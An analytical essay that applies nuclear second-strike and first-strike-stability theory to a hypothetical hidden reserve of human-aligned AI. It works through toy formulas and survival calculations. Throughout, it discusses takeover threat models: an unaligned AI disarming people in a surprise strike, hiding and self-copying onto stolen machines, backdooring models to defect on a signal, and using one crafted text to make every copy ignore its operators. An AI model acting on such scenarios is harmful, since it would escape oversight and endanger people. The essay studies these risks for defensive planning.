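# Survivable second-strike capacity and hidden reserves for human-aligned AI

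## Second strikes, counterforce and aligned AI

A second-strike capacity is the ability to retaliate after an attack meant to prevent retaliation. Several nuclear-armed states get theirs from missile submarines on long patrols in waters that an enemy cannot search in time. Similar reasoning might apply to artificial intelligence. Suppose that people have AI systems that act for them and stay under their control (aligned AI), and that another system pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject (unaligned AI). If the unaligned system disabled the aligned ones in a single attack, people would lose their most capable means of resisting it. One conceivable answer is a reserve of models, chips, power and operators, set aside so that some aligned AI survives the attack.

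No government or company has announced a hidden reserve for human-aligned AI, and no public evidence points to one. The proposal for such a reserve borrows its logic from nuclear strategy, so the nuclear terms are the natural place to begin.

### A submarine at sea

The United Kingdom has four missile submarines, all stationed at one naval base on the Clyde in Scotland, according to the UK government's August 2026 guide *The UK's nuclear deterrent*. Submarines have been the country's only means of delivering its own nuclear weapons since 1998. The UK government states elsewhere that at least one missile submarine has been on patrol at all times since 1969.

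If an enemy destroyed the Clyde base and every submarine in port without warning, the attack would be a first strike, meant to disable the opponent's means of fighting back before they could be used. It would also be a counterforce attack, because it would target weapons rather than the population or the economy. It might remove three-quarters of the fleet, but the submarine on patrol would still have its crew and Trident missiles, and could threaten the enemy's cities and bases as much as before. In *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025), the Congressional Research Service describes the mission of the equivalent American submarines as staying hidden at sea to show other countries that the United States has a survivable system for retaliating.

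Retaliation requires more than a submarine that survives the attack. Only the Prime Minister can authorize a British launch, and the instruction has to reach the submarine through British codes and equipment. Survivability, the probability that enough of a force still works after an attack, therefore depends on the whole chain of person entitled to give the order, communications link, crew and missile. An enemy that cannot find the submarine may attack another part of the chain.

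It also matters that the boat is already at sea. In a page of answers to common objections, the UK government argues against keeping the submarines in port and sending one out only when danger threatens. It says that a dormant force would be more open to a pre-emptive strike, and that a sudden departure in a crisis could look like preparation for war. Staying in port would weaken what strategists call first-strike stability, a condition in which neither side gains by attacking first, even in a crisis, because the enemy would have a reason to attack before a submarine sailed.

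A disarming strike can miss a few weapons and still succeed if the attacker can intercept them. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a blog post by pimpale, considers what future AI-assisted research would have to supply for such a strike to work: ways of locating submarines and mobile missile launchers, more precise guidance, and defenses against the missiles that get away. Whether the surviving weapons are enough to retaliate with therefore depends on the attacker's defenses as well as on the number left. Wolfe (2026), testifying to Congress for the US Navy command responsible for sea-based deterrence, called submarines the most survivable part of the American arsenal and said that their Trident missiles account for over two-thirds of the country's deployed warheads. This testimony comes from the program's own management, but it does show how heavily the United States relies on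 submarines.

### Punishment and denial

The submarine deters because an enemy expects to suffer more from the reply than it could gain from the attack. This is deterrence by punishment, since the submarine does nothing to shield the base on the Clyde. In *Strategic Deterrence*, the Naval History and Heritage Command likewise says of the American deterrent that guaranteed retaliation discourages an opponent from striking first.

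Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail, so that the attacker has little to gain. India followed this approach when it placed troops in difficult mountain terrain along its border with China. Chinese forces attacked anyway in September 1967, but they made no headway and withdrew. The troops were useful even after deterrence failed, because they could defend the passes. If India had relied on a threat of punishment instead, it would have had to choose between backing down and carrying out a reprisal that would also hurt India.

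Punishment also depends on more conditions than denial does. The defender has to know who attacked. The attacker has to value something that the defender can reach and destroy, and has to believe that the defender will retaliate even though doing so can no longer save what is lost. Denial requires mainly that the attacker expects to fail, and a defender can encourage that expectation with exercises and demonstrations. All of these conditions are harder to judge when the attacker is a machine with unfamiliar goals, so it matters a good deal whether a reserve of aligned AI would be meant for punishment or denial.

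### The strategy-stealing assumption

The worry about a first strike by an AI in particular comes from an argument about shares of power. In 2019 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence means money, computing power, knowledge, position and anything else that serves many ends, so people can gather it now and decide later how to use it.

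In Christiano's example, humans have 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI has the other 1%. If the assumption holds, the AI has no special way to grow faster than everyone else, because whatever method it uses to find good investments or useful technologies, people can have their aligned AI use an equally good one. Each side's share should then stay roughly the same. One might hope that, in expectation, at least 99% of the universe's resources end up serving purposes that humans like, which would make the unaligned AI a loss but not a catastrophe.

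The name comes from the strategy-stealing argument in game theory. Take a two-player game in which both sides have the same moves and an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if she were the second player. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. The real world is less tidy. Christiano relied on related results by Jessica Taylor about coalitions in games with many players. Those results hold only under narrow conditions, one of which is advance knowledge of what the other players will do. He listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, including that people may not manage to align their AI and that human bodies are more fragile than machines. He offered the assumption both as a premise for other arguments and as something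 worth trying to make true. Some readers took his list of failures as a reason to drop the idea.

A successful disarming attack breaks the assumption in an especially simple way. Let *p* be the probability that the unaligned AI carries one out and leaves people with nothing, and suppose that otherwise the shares stay put. The share that people can expect to hold in the end is then

0.99 × (1 − *p*).

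If *p* is 0.5, the 99% falls to about 50%. Raising the human share from 99% to 99.9% would add less than half a percentage point to that figure, while lowering *p* from 0.5 to 0.4 would add almost ten. These numbers only illustrate why a larger share helps so little when a side can lose all of it at once. The majority's advantage comes from what it could do over many years, and the attack happens before it has had that time.

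People could also strike first, but an unaligned AI would have a much better chance of doing so. Defenders of the assumption are right that it does not require people to watch the AI's move and then repeat it, which would be too late. It requires only that people have some equally good strategy of their own, and a side with 99% of the resources ought to be able to crush a side with 1%. But to strike first, people would have to know that the unaligned AI existed, that it was hostile, and where it was running. An AI with 1% of the world's resources could hide all three, at least for a time, whereas everyone else's data centers, power grids and governments are in plain view.

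A reserve is meant to restore the advantage of holding a large share of the world's resources. Suppose people hold 99% and an AI holds 1%. If people keep 2% where the AI's attack cannot reach it, and the attack destroys their other 97%, they remain ahead with twice the AI's resources. But if the AI captures the 97% instead, it has 49 times as much as they do. Nuclear planners can mostly ignore capture, because a missile destroyed in its silo is of no use to either side. An AI could use captured chips and power stations, so a reserve that looks large enough when the attack destroys everything else could be far too small if the AI takes it.

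### What a reserve would contain

A model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the software that runs them are files, so anyone who has them can easily copy them and store the copies in a vault. Protecting aligned AI takes more than this, because stored weights can't do anything until they are run. Running them requires many specialized chips, with electricity and cooling for as long as the work lasts. The AI also needs network links to get information about the outside world and to affect it. Finally, it needs people on site who can start the system, judge whether it is working properly, tell it what to do and repair it.

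As with the submarine, the weakest part limits the whole reserve. A thousand copies of the weights give no more capability than one copy if only a single surviving site can run them. The parts also differ in how long they last. Weights can be stored indefinitely and chips for years, but both fall behind as newer ones appear. Backup electricity is limited to what fuel tanks and batteries can supply, and skilled people have to eat, sleep, practice and be reachable. Attackers can also target the reserve through any network connection it uses to act.

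The reserve's requirements depend on which of three possible jobs it has. It could retaliate, for instance by shutting down the data centers where the unaligned AI runs or by cutting off their power. A reserve with this job is most like a missile submarine, because it can stay silent for years, provided that the attacker knows it exists and that the reserve can find its targets when needed. But retaliation also depends more than the other two jobs on the attacker having something to lose, and a system that has copied itself onto thousands of rented or stolen machines may have no equivalent of a capital city to threaten.

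A reserve meant for rebuilding would restart aligned AI after the attack, from stored weights and spare hardware, and help people restore what they had lost. It could stay disconnected and switched off until then, which makes it comparatively easy to hide. But a reserve that takes two months to start is of little use if the contest is over in two weeks. Once its stock of chips runs out, it also depends on whether any factory that can make more has survived.

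The remaining job is to keep finding intrusions, repairing software and protecting water, power and communications during the attack. This is denial in the strict sense, and it would be valuable even if nothing could deter the attacker. The comparison with a missile submarine no longer holds here, because a submarine can hide while it waits for orders, whereas a network defender has to work continuously in contact with the systems under attack and so cannot be switched off, disconnected or silent. A single installation could hardly do all three jobs well, so serious planners would have to specify which one it was for.

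The closest published proposal concerns states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. MAIM requires every state's AI projects to be vulnerable, which conflicts with keeping some aligned AI safe from attack in a reserve. If a government hid part of its computing power as a precaution against an unaligned AI, its rivals might think it was trying to escape the threat of sabotage that keeps the peace.

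### How a first strike could arrive

An attack on the reserve could be physical. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarizes the attacks that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang foresee between rival states as cyberattacks on data centers and "kinetic" strikes (bombs, missiles or sabotage) on computing and energy infrastructure. An unaligned AI would need weapons, or people willing to use them, to carry out physical strikes. The familiar defenses make sense against such strikes. Hardening makes a site more difficult to damage once the attacker has found it. Dispersal spreads capability over many sites so that no single attack removes it, and concealment keeps the attacker from learning where the sites are or that they exist.

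Dispersing a reserve protects it less if one software attack can disable every site. Suppose that a reserve has ten sites and that an attacker has a 90% chance of disabling each one. If the ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one site survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But if all ten sites run an operating system with the same flaw, and the attacker has a 90% chance of exploiting it everywhere at once, the chance that any site survives falls to 10%, the same as for a single site. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one flaw or attack disables every copy. Placing the sites farther apart does not prevent it. Running different software at different sites might help, and so might cutting the sites off from any network, though they could then no longer do the work that requires one.

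The attacker could also corrupt the reserve before anyone thinks a conflict has begun. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that a national AI program built on today's supply chains would risk having Chinese sabotage tools deep inside its data center hardware, and that moving those supply chains to the United States would take years. The models themselves could also be sabotaged. Someone who can tamper with the training data or alter the weights might produce a model that behaves well in every test but fails, or starts working for the attacker, when it receives a particular signal. An unaligned AI that already helps to write code and train other models would be well placed to try this.

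Making more copies then offers no protection, because each copy has the same fault. Thick walls and secret vault locations don't help either. Models have to be checked before they enter the reserve, which raises the general problem of telling an aligned model from one that only appears to be aligned.

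## Theory: when a vulnerable reserve invites attack

Even if people have checked every model in the reserve and all of them are sound, the reserve could still make an attack more likely. If it threatens an unaligned AI that can destroy it by attacking early, it gives the AI a reason to do so. American strategists faced the same problem with bombers on open runways and missiles in weak silos, and they developed some fairly simple mathematics for judging whether a force deters or attracts an attack.

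### Reciprocal fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling considered how fear of an attack might lead to one. He wrote it for RAND, an American research organization that did much of the early work on nuclear strategy. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may shoot because he guesses what the householder is thinking. Schelling wanted to know whether two rational players could get into a war this way, with each one's fear increasing the other's until a small initial probability of attack became a large one. He called this a "multiplier" effect.

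A toy version shows how the multiplier depends on vulnerability. Let each side have a 5% chance of attacking for reasons of its own, such as an accident or a false alarm. For every percentage point of danger that it sees from the other side, let it add *b* points to its own chance of attacking. The chances settle where *q* = 0.05 + *bq*, so that

*q* = 0.05 / (1 − *b*).

If *b* is 0.5, each side has a 10% chance of attacking. The chance rises to 25% at 0.8, and an attack is certain at 0.95. The value of *b* depends on how much a side would lose by letting the other attack first, so a side whose forces would mostly survive can keep it low. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling accordingly called for forces that could survive an attack and did not have to be used at the first alarm.

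Now suppose one side is people and the other is an unaligned AI that expects them to shut it down if they discover it. Both start with a *b* of 0.8, and each has a 25% chance of attacking. People then build a reserve that would survive a first strike, which lets them investigate an alarm before they act on it, and their *b* falls to 0.2. Their chance of attacking drops to 7%. The AI's chance drops to 11%, although nothing about the AI has changed, because it has less reason to expect a hasty shutdown. A vulnerable reserve has the opposite effect. People who would lose it by waiting have to use it early, and an AI that understands this has to act even earlier. The numbers are invented, and the AI's responses depend on it reading human intentions correctly.

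### Brinkmanship and backing down

States in a crisis usually have more choices than to attack or wait. In the brinkmanship models that the political scientist Robert Powell published in 1988 and 1990, neither state would start a nuclear war on purpose, but each can raise the risk that one starts anyway. A state either escalates, which adds to the shared risk, or backs down. How far it will go depends on the values it puts on winning (*w*), backing down (*s*) and disaster (*d*). It will accept a probability of disaster up to

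(*w* − *s*) / (*w* − *d*).

If winning is worth 10, backing down −10 and disaster −190, the limit is 20/200, or 10%. If both states knew each other's limits, the one with the lower limit would back down at once. In Powell's models, each state is unsure of the other's limit and escalates partly to find out, so the state with the lower limit can sometimes win by bluffing.

A reserve would raise the highest risk of disaster that people would accept. If it made disaster about half as bad for them, say −90 instead of −190, they would tolerate a 20% risk. This would strengthen their position in a confrontation with an AI, but they might also let the shared danger climb twice as high before giving way.

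Whether a first-strike advantage leads to war can also depend on the option of backing down. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, studied games that are completely stable even though the side that strikes first has an advantage, and identified four general conditions that ensure this stability. Such a game could be stable if conceding is better for a state than war. A state that fears attack would then concede rather than preempt, and an opponent who knows this would have less to fear from waiting. People and an unaligned AI may have no such way out. For the AI, conceding probably means that people switch it off or retrain it, which could be as bad for its goals as losing a fight. People who conceded to a system that kept growing stronger might never get another chance to resist.

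### The cost of going first

In the 1980s analysts at RAND turned the incentive to attack into a number. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, compared the cost of striking first with the cost of waiting and risking an enemy first strike. Glenn Kent and David Thaler developed the method in RAND's *First-Strike Stability*, a report of 1989. The index that came out of this work is the ratio

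*C*₁ / *C*₂,

where *C*₁ is the cost to a side of striking first and taking a weakened reply, and *C*₂ is the cost of waiting and taking the enemy's full first strike. An index near 1 means that a side gains little by going first, while an index near 0 means that it gains a great deal. When the sides are unequal, analysts work out the ratio for each and multiply the two.

In Schelling's problem, a side that strikes incurs *C*₁ for certain, while a side that waits incurs *C*₂ only if the other attacks. If it believes the other will attack with probability *q*, striking looks better once *q* exceeds *C*₁/*C*₂. With an index of 0.6, a side will wait until it puts the chance of an attack above 60%, and with an index of 0.2 that threshold falls to 20%.

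Canavan (1997), in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives a version for two equal sides that a reader can work by hand. Let *F* be the number of warheads that a first strike lands on things the victim values, such as cities and industry, and let *S* be the number that the victim's surviving missiles send back. Let *k* be 1 divided by the number of valued targets. Then

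*C*₁ = [(1 − e^(−*kS*)) + *L* e^(−*kF*)] / (1 + *L*)

*C*₂ = [(1 − e^(−*kF*)) + *L* e^(−*kS*)] / (1 + *L*).

The first term in each bracket is the damage a side suffers. The second is the damage it wanted to inflict but didn't, and *L* is the weight the side gives to that shortfall. The exponentials account for diminishing returns, since the thousandth warhead to land on a country adds less harm than the tenth.

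Suppose two sides each have 1,000 valued targets and 1,000 missiles with three warheads apiece. Each warhead has a 60% chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at. The attacker sends 70% of its 3,000 warheads against the enemy's missiles, an average of 2.1 per missile, so each missile survives with probability 0.4^2.1, or about 15%. That leaves 146 missiles carrying 438 warheads, while the attacker's other 900 warheads fall on valued targets. If each side cares only about damage to itself (*L* = 0), then *C*₁ is 0.35, *C*₂ is 0.59 and the index is 0.60. Canavan also gets about 0.6, and finds that *L* makes little difference for forces like these.

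If each missile carries one warhead instead of three, the attacker can no longer destroy several missiles for each one it launches. Its best plan is to send only a quarter of its warheads against missiles. About 795 warheads survive to retaliate, 750 fall on valued targets, and the index is about 1. The larger force was therefore unstable because each missile carried several warheads, which made it both a greater threat and a better target. A reserve that keeps most of its chips at two or three large sites has a similar weakness, because each successful attack removes a large share of them.

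Reducing the number of weapons does not necessarily increase stability. Kent and his co-authors judged in 1988 that American and Soviet forces were not unduly unstable, but that cutting them could make matters worse unless the two countries also based the remaining weapons better. Schelling had already pointed out in *The strategy of conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) that a low ceiling on missiles could be more dangerous than a high one. He supposed that a country needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and that each enemy missile has a 50% chance of destroying one of them. If the country has 200 missiles, the enemy must fire about 200 to bring it down to 100. If it has 400, the enemy must fire about 800, and if it has 800, about 2,400. If both sides have the same limit, the country is therefore much safer when that limit is high.

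The argument also applies to a reserve if the attacker uses bombs or saboteurs, which run out. An AI that has found a working software attack can repeat it against the 800th site with almost no extra effort, so the advantage of having many sites mostly disappears.

Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, also concluded that nationwide missile defenses on either side would generally erode first-strike stability. Canavan's formulas show how this could happen. If both sides could stop 300 warheads, the first strike on valued targets would fall from 900 to 600, a loss of a third, but the reply would fall from 438 to 138, a loss of more than two-thirds. The index would fall from 0.60 to 0.29. A retaliatory reserve would have the same problem if the unaligned AI had protected its data centers well enough to withstand retaliation by a few survivors.

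In *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability*, a talk at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Chrzanowski (1991) called the importance of survivable basing the self-evident lesson of the calculations he discussed. He also warned that if a few intelligence and command centers greatly increase what the surviving weapons can do, an enemy has a reason to attack those centers first, however well the weapons are hidden. In an AI reserve, the equivalent might be the one office that holds the decryption keys for the stored weights, or a communications link that every site needs before it may act.

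### How many sites survive

Calculating the index requires an estimate of how many of the reserve's sites survive an attack. Suppose there are ten sites. The attacker finds each one with probability 0.8 and destroys a site it has found with probability 0.9, so it destroys any given site with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Each site therefore survives with probability 0.28, and on average 2.8 of the ten are left.

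An average does not show the risk of a bad outcome. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one site survives is 1 − 0.72¹⁰, or 96%, but one site may not be enough. Chrzanowski distinguished first-strike stability from the sufficiency of what is left. He estimated that under pessimistic assumptions the United States could still land about 2,500 warheads in reply, at a time when roughly half the value of some 6,000 Soviet targets lay in the most valuable 1,500. He could call that sufficient because he had some idea of what the warheads had to achieve. If a reserve needs at least three working sites, its chance of success against the same attacks is only 56%, according to the binomial formula (which adds up the chances of exactly three survivors, exactly four, and so on).

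Concealment and hardening are interchangeable in this calculation because only the product of the chances of discovery and destruction matters. If better concealment lowers the chance of discovery from 0.8 to 0.6, the attacker eliminates each site with probability 0.54, and the chance that three survive rises from 56% to 91%. Hardening that lowered the chance of destruction from 0.9 to 0.675 would have the same effect. Planners could buy whichever cost less if they knew how much each measure changed the probabilities.

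The main weakness of these figures is that they assume sites fail independently, which leaves out common-mode failures, where all the sites fail together. If such a failure has a probability of 0.2, the chance that at least one site survives falls to 0.8 × 0.96, or 77%, and the chance that at least three survive falls to 45%. Adding sites can't raise either figure above 80%, because the new sites would fail along with the rest.

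Sites can fail together even without a shared flaw. Suppose nobody knows how good the attacker is, and it is equally likely to eliminate each site 50% of the time or 94% of the time, which still averages 72%. The chance that at least one of ten sites survives is then 73%, compared with 96% before, because all the sites face the same attacker and a strong one puts every site at high risk. Additional sites do help here, but twenty raise the chance only to 85%. Discovery can also expose many sites at once, for instance if the attacker steals a single list of addresses or notices that every site bought the same unusual cooling equipment.

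### Why copies share flaws

Copies of one model make the common-mode term large because, with the same weights and settings, they respond to the same input in nearly the same way, whereas two soldiers with the same training may react differently to a trick. If an attacker finds a text that makes one copy reveal its keys or ignore its operators, it can send that text to all of them. An attacker that has stolen a copy can also practice on it in private. Similar hardware adds other shared flaws, such as a fault in the chips' built-in software or in the program that distributes work among them. If the sites take updates from one source, a single corrupted update reaches all of them.

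Several modest risks of this kind add up quickly. Suppose the chance of a fatal flaw is 8% in the model, 5% in the chips, 6% in the software that runs them and 3% in the update system. If the four risks are independent, the chance of at least one fatal flaw is 1 − 0.92 × 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.97, or about 20%. These figures are hypothetical, and no published study seems to have estimated the total for a real set of AI sites. The example shows only that planners could reach a worrying total without believing that any one part was badly made.

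The United States keeps nuclear weapons on submarines, land-based missiles and bombers so that a single failure won't disable them all. Chrzanowski worried that deep cuts would use up the insurance this provides. If, after such cuts, an advance in Soviet submarine hunting or a technical fault across the fleet had made the submarines ineffective, the country would have been much closer to having too few weapons left.

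A reserve could do something similar by giving half of its sites a different model, made by a different developer and running on different chips. The table compares the options, assuming that each site still has a 0.28 chance of survival and each design has an independent 20% chance of a common-mode failure. The top row assumes no common-mode failure.

| Reserve | At least one site survives | At least three survive |
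|---|---|---|
| 10 sites, no common-mode failure | 96% | 56% |
| 10 sites, one design | 77% | 45% |
| 20 sites, one design | 80% | 76% |
| 10 sites, two designs | 87% | 40% |
| 20 sites, two designs | 95% | 79% |

With ten sites, adding a second design raises the chance that something survives from 77% to 87%, a level that no number of identical sites could reach. But it slightly lowers the chance that three sites survive, because the reserve now has two ways to lose half its sites, and the remaining five will seldom yield three survivors. With twenty sites, the second design improves both figures. Diversity therefore suits a reserve meant to keep one working system for rebuilding, while a reserve that needs several sites working at once has to be large before diversity helps.

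The benefit also depends on the two designs not sharing flaws. Models from two developers may have learned from much of the same text, and two kinds of chip may come from the same factory. If there is a 5% chance of a flaw that both designs share, the ceiling on survival drops from 96% to 91%. A second design also gives an attacker another way in, which raises the chance of losing at least one whole group of sites to a design flaw from 20% to 36%. This is tolerable if the attacker only breaks what it reaches, but much less so if it can capture the sites and use their chips. Maintaining two designs would also cost more, and the price of real sites will limit how much variety anyone can afford.

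### A race without a second strike

A recent model of AI competition denies that nuclear reasoning of this kind applies. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, studies a race between two powers to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. David Tan, a finance scholar, compares the race with a nuclear standoff in which a country will strike first only if the prize is worth at least

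*V** = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

Here *V** is the smallest prize that makes a first strike worthwhile. *I* is the cost of mounting the attack, *π* is the probability that the attack disarms the enemy before the enemy can retaliate, and *D* is the damage the attacker suffers if the attack fails to do so. The formula sets the expected payoff from attacking equal to zero, the payoff from not attacking.

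With *I* = 10 and *D* = 100, the threshold is 1,000 when the attack's chance of success, *π*, is 10%. It falls to 120 at 50% and to 22 at 90%. A secure second-strike force deters by keeping *π* low, which is also when its threat of damage matters most.

In the AGI race, *π* means something else: the probability that the deployed AI is aligned with the power that deploys it. If it is, the leader takes the prize *V* and the follower gets almost nothing. If it isn't, both suffer the catastrophe *D*. The leader's expected payoff is *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the follower's is −(1 − *π*)*D*. When Tan sets them equal, the catastrophe cancels, and each power should deploy as soon as the prize is worth

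*I* / *π*.

At *π* = 0.5 that threshold is 20, but deployment brings an expected gain only when the prize exceeds 120. Tan calls the range between these figures the suicide region, because rivals in it deploy even though each expects to lose. A worse catastrophe widens this region. A power that thinks its rival is more careless has even more reason to go first. If it gives its own AI a 50% chance of being aligned and its rival's 45%, the threshold falls from 20 to 10.

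Tan concludes that there is no credible threat of a second strike in an AGI race. This conclusion assumes that the follower's share of the prize is close to zero, because the winner's AI would dominate every field at once. A reserve that survived would challenge this assumption. In the general form of the model, where the follower keeps a share *s*, the threshold becomes *I* / ((1 − 2*s*)*π*). But a small reserve raises the threshold only slightly. If the follower keeps 2% of the prize, the threshold at *π* = 0.5 rises from 20 to 21. The follower would have to keep about 45% to close the suicide region.

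A small reserve could matter more by inflicting a loss on the leader that the follower doesn't share. Suppose it has the 77% chance of surviving calculated above for ten similar sites, and that if it survives it does 100 units of damage to the leader, whether or not the leader's AI is aligned. The threshold then rises from 20 to 174. Tan seeks a similar effect through law, proposing that a developer post a bond before deploying an AI and lose it if the AI has no independent safety certificate. But it is hard to show that a reserve could do 100 units of damage to a power whose AI dominates every field, and Tan's premise is that it could not.

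The nuclear case also differs from the AGI race partly because Tan makes different assumptions about waiting. In his nuclear formula a country that waits is safe, while in his race a power that waits sees its rival deploy. Suppose instead that a country in the nuclear standoff believes its enemy will strike with probability *q* if it waits, causing a loss of *D*. Its threshold for striking first becomes (*I* + (1 − *π* − *q*)*D*) / *π*. At *π* = 0.5, a *q* of 0.3 lowers the threshold from 120 to 60, and a *q* of 0.5 lowers it to 20. Schelling's reciprocal fear can thus bring the threshold in a nuclear standoff down to that of the AGI race. Tan acknowledges that in a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, mutual restraint can be stable when misalignment would do more harm than the first mover gains. He replies that their players choose before the race has started, while his are already in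 it.

But his model is about two human powers, and a reserve for aligned AI would face an attacker that is an AI. Such an AI need not share in the human catastrophe, so no terms cancel, and the nuclear formula fits better than the one for the race. Let *π* be the chance that its attack eliminates the reserve. With ten sites and no common-mode failure, *π* is under 4% and the AI's threshold is about 2,840. Adding the 20% common-mode failure lowers the threshold to about 380. If the reserve needs three surviving sites to be of any use, the threshold is 100.

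These thresholds assume that the survivors can hurt the AI. If they can't, *D* is zero and the formula reduces to *I*/*π*, which gives thresholds of 43 for the 77% reserve and 18 for the one that needs three sites. Some deterrence remains, because an attack that will probably fail is a poor use of resources. This deterrence by denial depends entirely on the reserve being hard to destroy.

### Attackers that the models leave out

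The analysis so far assumes that the attacker knows its chance of success, or at least acts on its best guess. Uncertainty alone wouldn't deter an attacker that maximizes its expected payoff, since only the average chance of success matters in these formulas. The result changes if the attacker can learn more before deciding. Suppose that the prize is 100 and that the attacker's chance of success is either 90% or 10%, with equal probability. If it attacks without knowing which, it has a 50% chance of success and an expected loss of 10, so it holds back. If it can test the defenses unnoticed, it will attack only in the favorable case, where it expects to gain 70, so its expected gain before the test is 35. A reserve's defenders would therefore have good reason to detect small probes, and perhaps to make their results misleading. An attacker that has never heard of the reserve overestimates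 its chance of success and attacks when holding back would serve it better.

Human leaders also misjudge these things. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, considered leaders who strike out of desperation and make erratic estimates of how much they would lose by going second. Analysts of his time could at least draw on history and psychology to guess how a frightened leader might behave, and experimenters can put people into simplified versions of the game. But for an unaligned AI with unfamiliar goals, it isn't clear what should go into the formulas. *D* might be near zero for a system that can tolerate losing most of its copies. *V* might exceed any threshold a defender could build if the AI's goals can absorb any amount of resources. An AI with a more modest goal might prefer a small certain gain to any fight.

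The models also barely cover an attacker that can wait. Tan draws on real options theory, which deals with the value of delaying an investment, but he calculates his thresholds by comparing payoffs at a single moment. Suppose an AI values victory at 200 and has a 50% chance of disarming people today, for an expected gain of 40. If another year of research would raise its chance to 90%, the expected gain becomes 160. It does better to wait unless people have more than a 75% chance of discovering and stopping it during the year. A reserve that deters it now may not deter it next year, and the defenders would get no sign that anything had changed. Better detection would make waiting less attractive, but it would also bring the attack forward to a time when it is less likely to succeed.

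Waiting can also favor the defenders, in which case the dangerous time is while they are still building. If the same AI has a 90% chance of success before the reserve is finished and a 23% chance afterwards, it expects to gain 160 by attacking now and to lose 41 by attacking later. Tan describes a comparable danger in the race between powers, where good monitoring keeps both sides calm until the one that is behind sees its rival about to finish and rushes to deploy. A government that built a reserve in plain view, one site at a time, would reveal how long the AI had left to attack.

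A patient, unaligned AI might never need to attack the reserve. If it could not disarm people, it might instead acquire computing power, money and influence in small steps, none serious enough to make people use the reserve. Strategists describe a similar problem as the stability-instability paradox, in which two sides may feel safer fighting smaller wars once nuclear war has become too destructive for either to start. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, models when this should happen and mentions the dispute over whether the 1998 nuclear tests prompted the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil or whether it broke out despite them.

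## Arguments for and against applying nuclear logic to AI

Nuclear planners also worry about opponents who advance in small steps, but they can at least assume that the opponent has cities to lose and that a destroyed warhead stays destroyed. The formulas for first-strike stability rely on similar assumptions. If an unaligned AI violates those assumptions, the formulas may give misleading results even when people choose the numbers carefully.

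### The case for a protected force

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Michael Mazarr credits the nuclear peace of the Cold War to guaranteed retaliation. He proposes that the United States hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, harden likely targets, add spare capacity and defend all of it against physical and online attacks. Mazarr is thinking mainly of China, but the argument applies to any opponent that compares the gain from attacking with the gain from waiting. Such an opponent has less reason to attack if it expects aligned AI to survive, because it would start a war without eliminating its competitor.

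The strategy-stealing assumption suggests that a survivable reserve of human-aligned AI is feasible. An unaligned AI might survive by copying its weights to rented servers, running on several kinds of chip, or hiding a dormant copy. None of these methods depends on the AI's goals, so aligned AI could use them too. People would also have some advantages, since they can lease data centers openly, guard them with soldiers, and sign long contracts for electricity. If an AI with 1% of the world's resources can hide from everyone else, people with the other 99% should be able to hide a reserve from it.

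This symmetry fails if aligned AI cannot use the strategies it is supposed to copy. Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, raised this problem in the comments on Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). Dai described a corrigible AI as one that respects what its users want in the short term, including their mistakes, and argued that it will do worse than an AI that plans without these limits. For example, users who don't understand a subtle strategy can't tell their AI to copy it.

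Christiano replied that short-term wishes can be broad, such as making money and keeping the user in control of it. Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower ones, such as scheduling an appointment or fixing a bug without introducing new problems. Christiano answered that those examples belonged to an intermediate step in training, and that the finished system would learn from an even smarter AI, which would know as much as any unaligned AI about which resources are worth having.

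An aligned AI can use most of an unaligned AI's methods of hiding, but it can't put itself beyond everyone's reach. An unaligned AI can copy itself to a thousand unknown machines without permission. If an aligned AI did so on its own initiative, people would have lost control of it, and it would no longer count as aligned. People can approve a plan for hiding in advance, but somebody must still be able to find the copies, correct them and switch them off, and an attacker can target that person.

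### Copies that cost almost nothing

A country that loses a warhead has to build another, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. Suppose people store 1,000 copies in separate places, and an attacker has a 99% chance of finding and erasing each one. If the attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of erasing all the copies is about 1 in 23,000.

But the attacker can copy itself just as easily, so destroying the data center where it runs may remove only one of many copies. Copies are also easy to steal. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney judge that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Theft between states might preserve a rough balance by letting the country that is behind catch up. An unaligned AI that stole a reserve's model could do more harm, for example by altering the copy and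 presenting it to people as their own surviving system.

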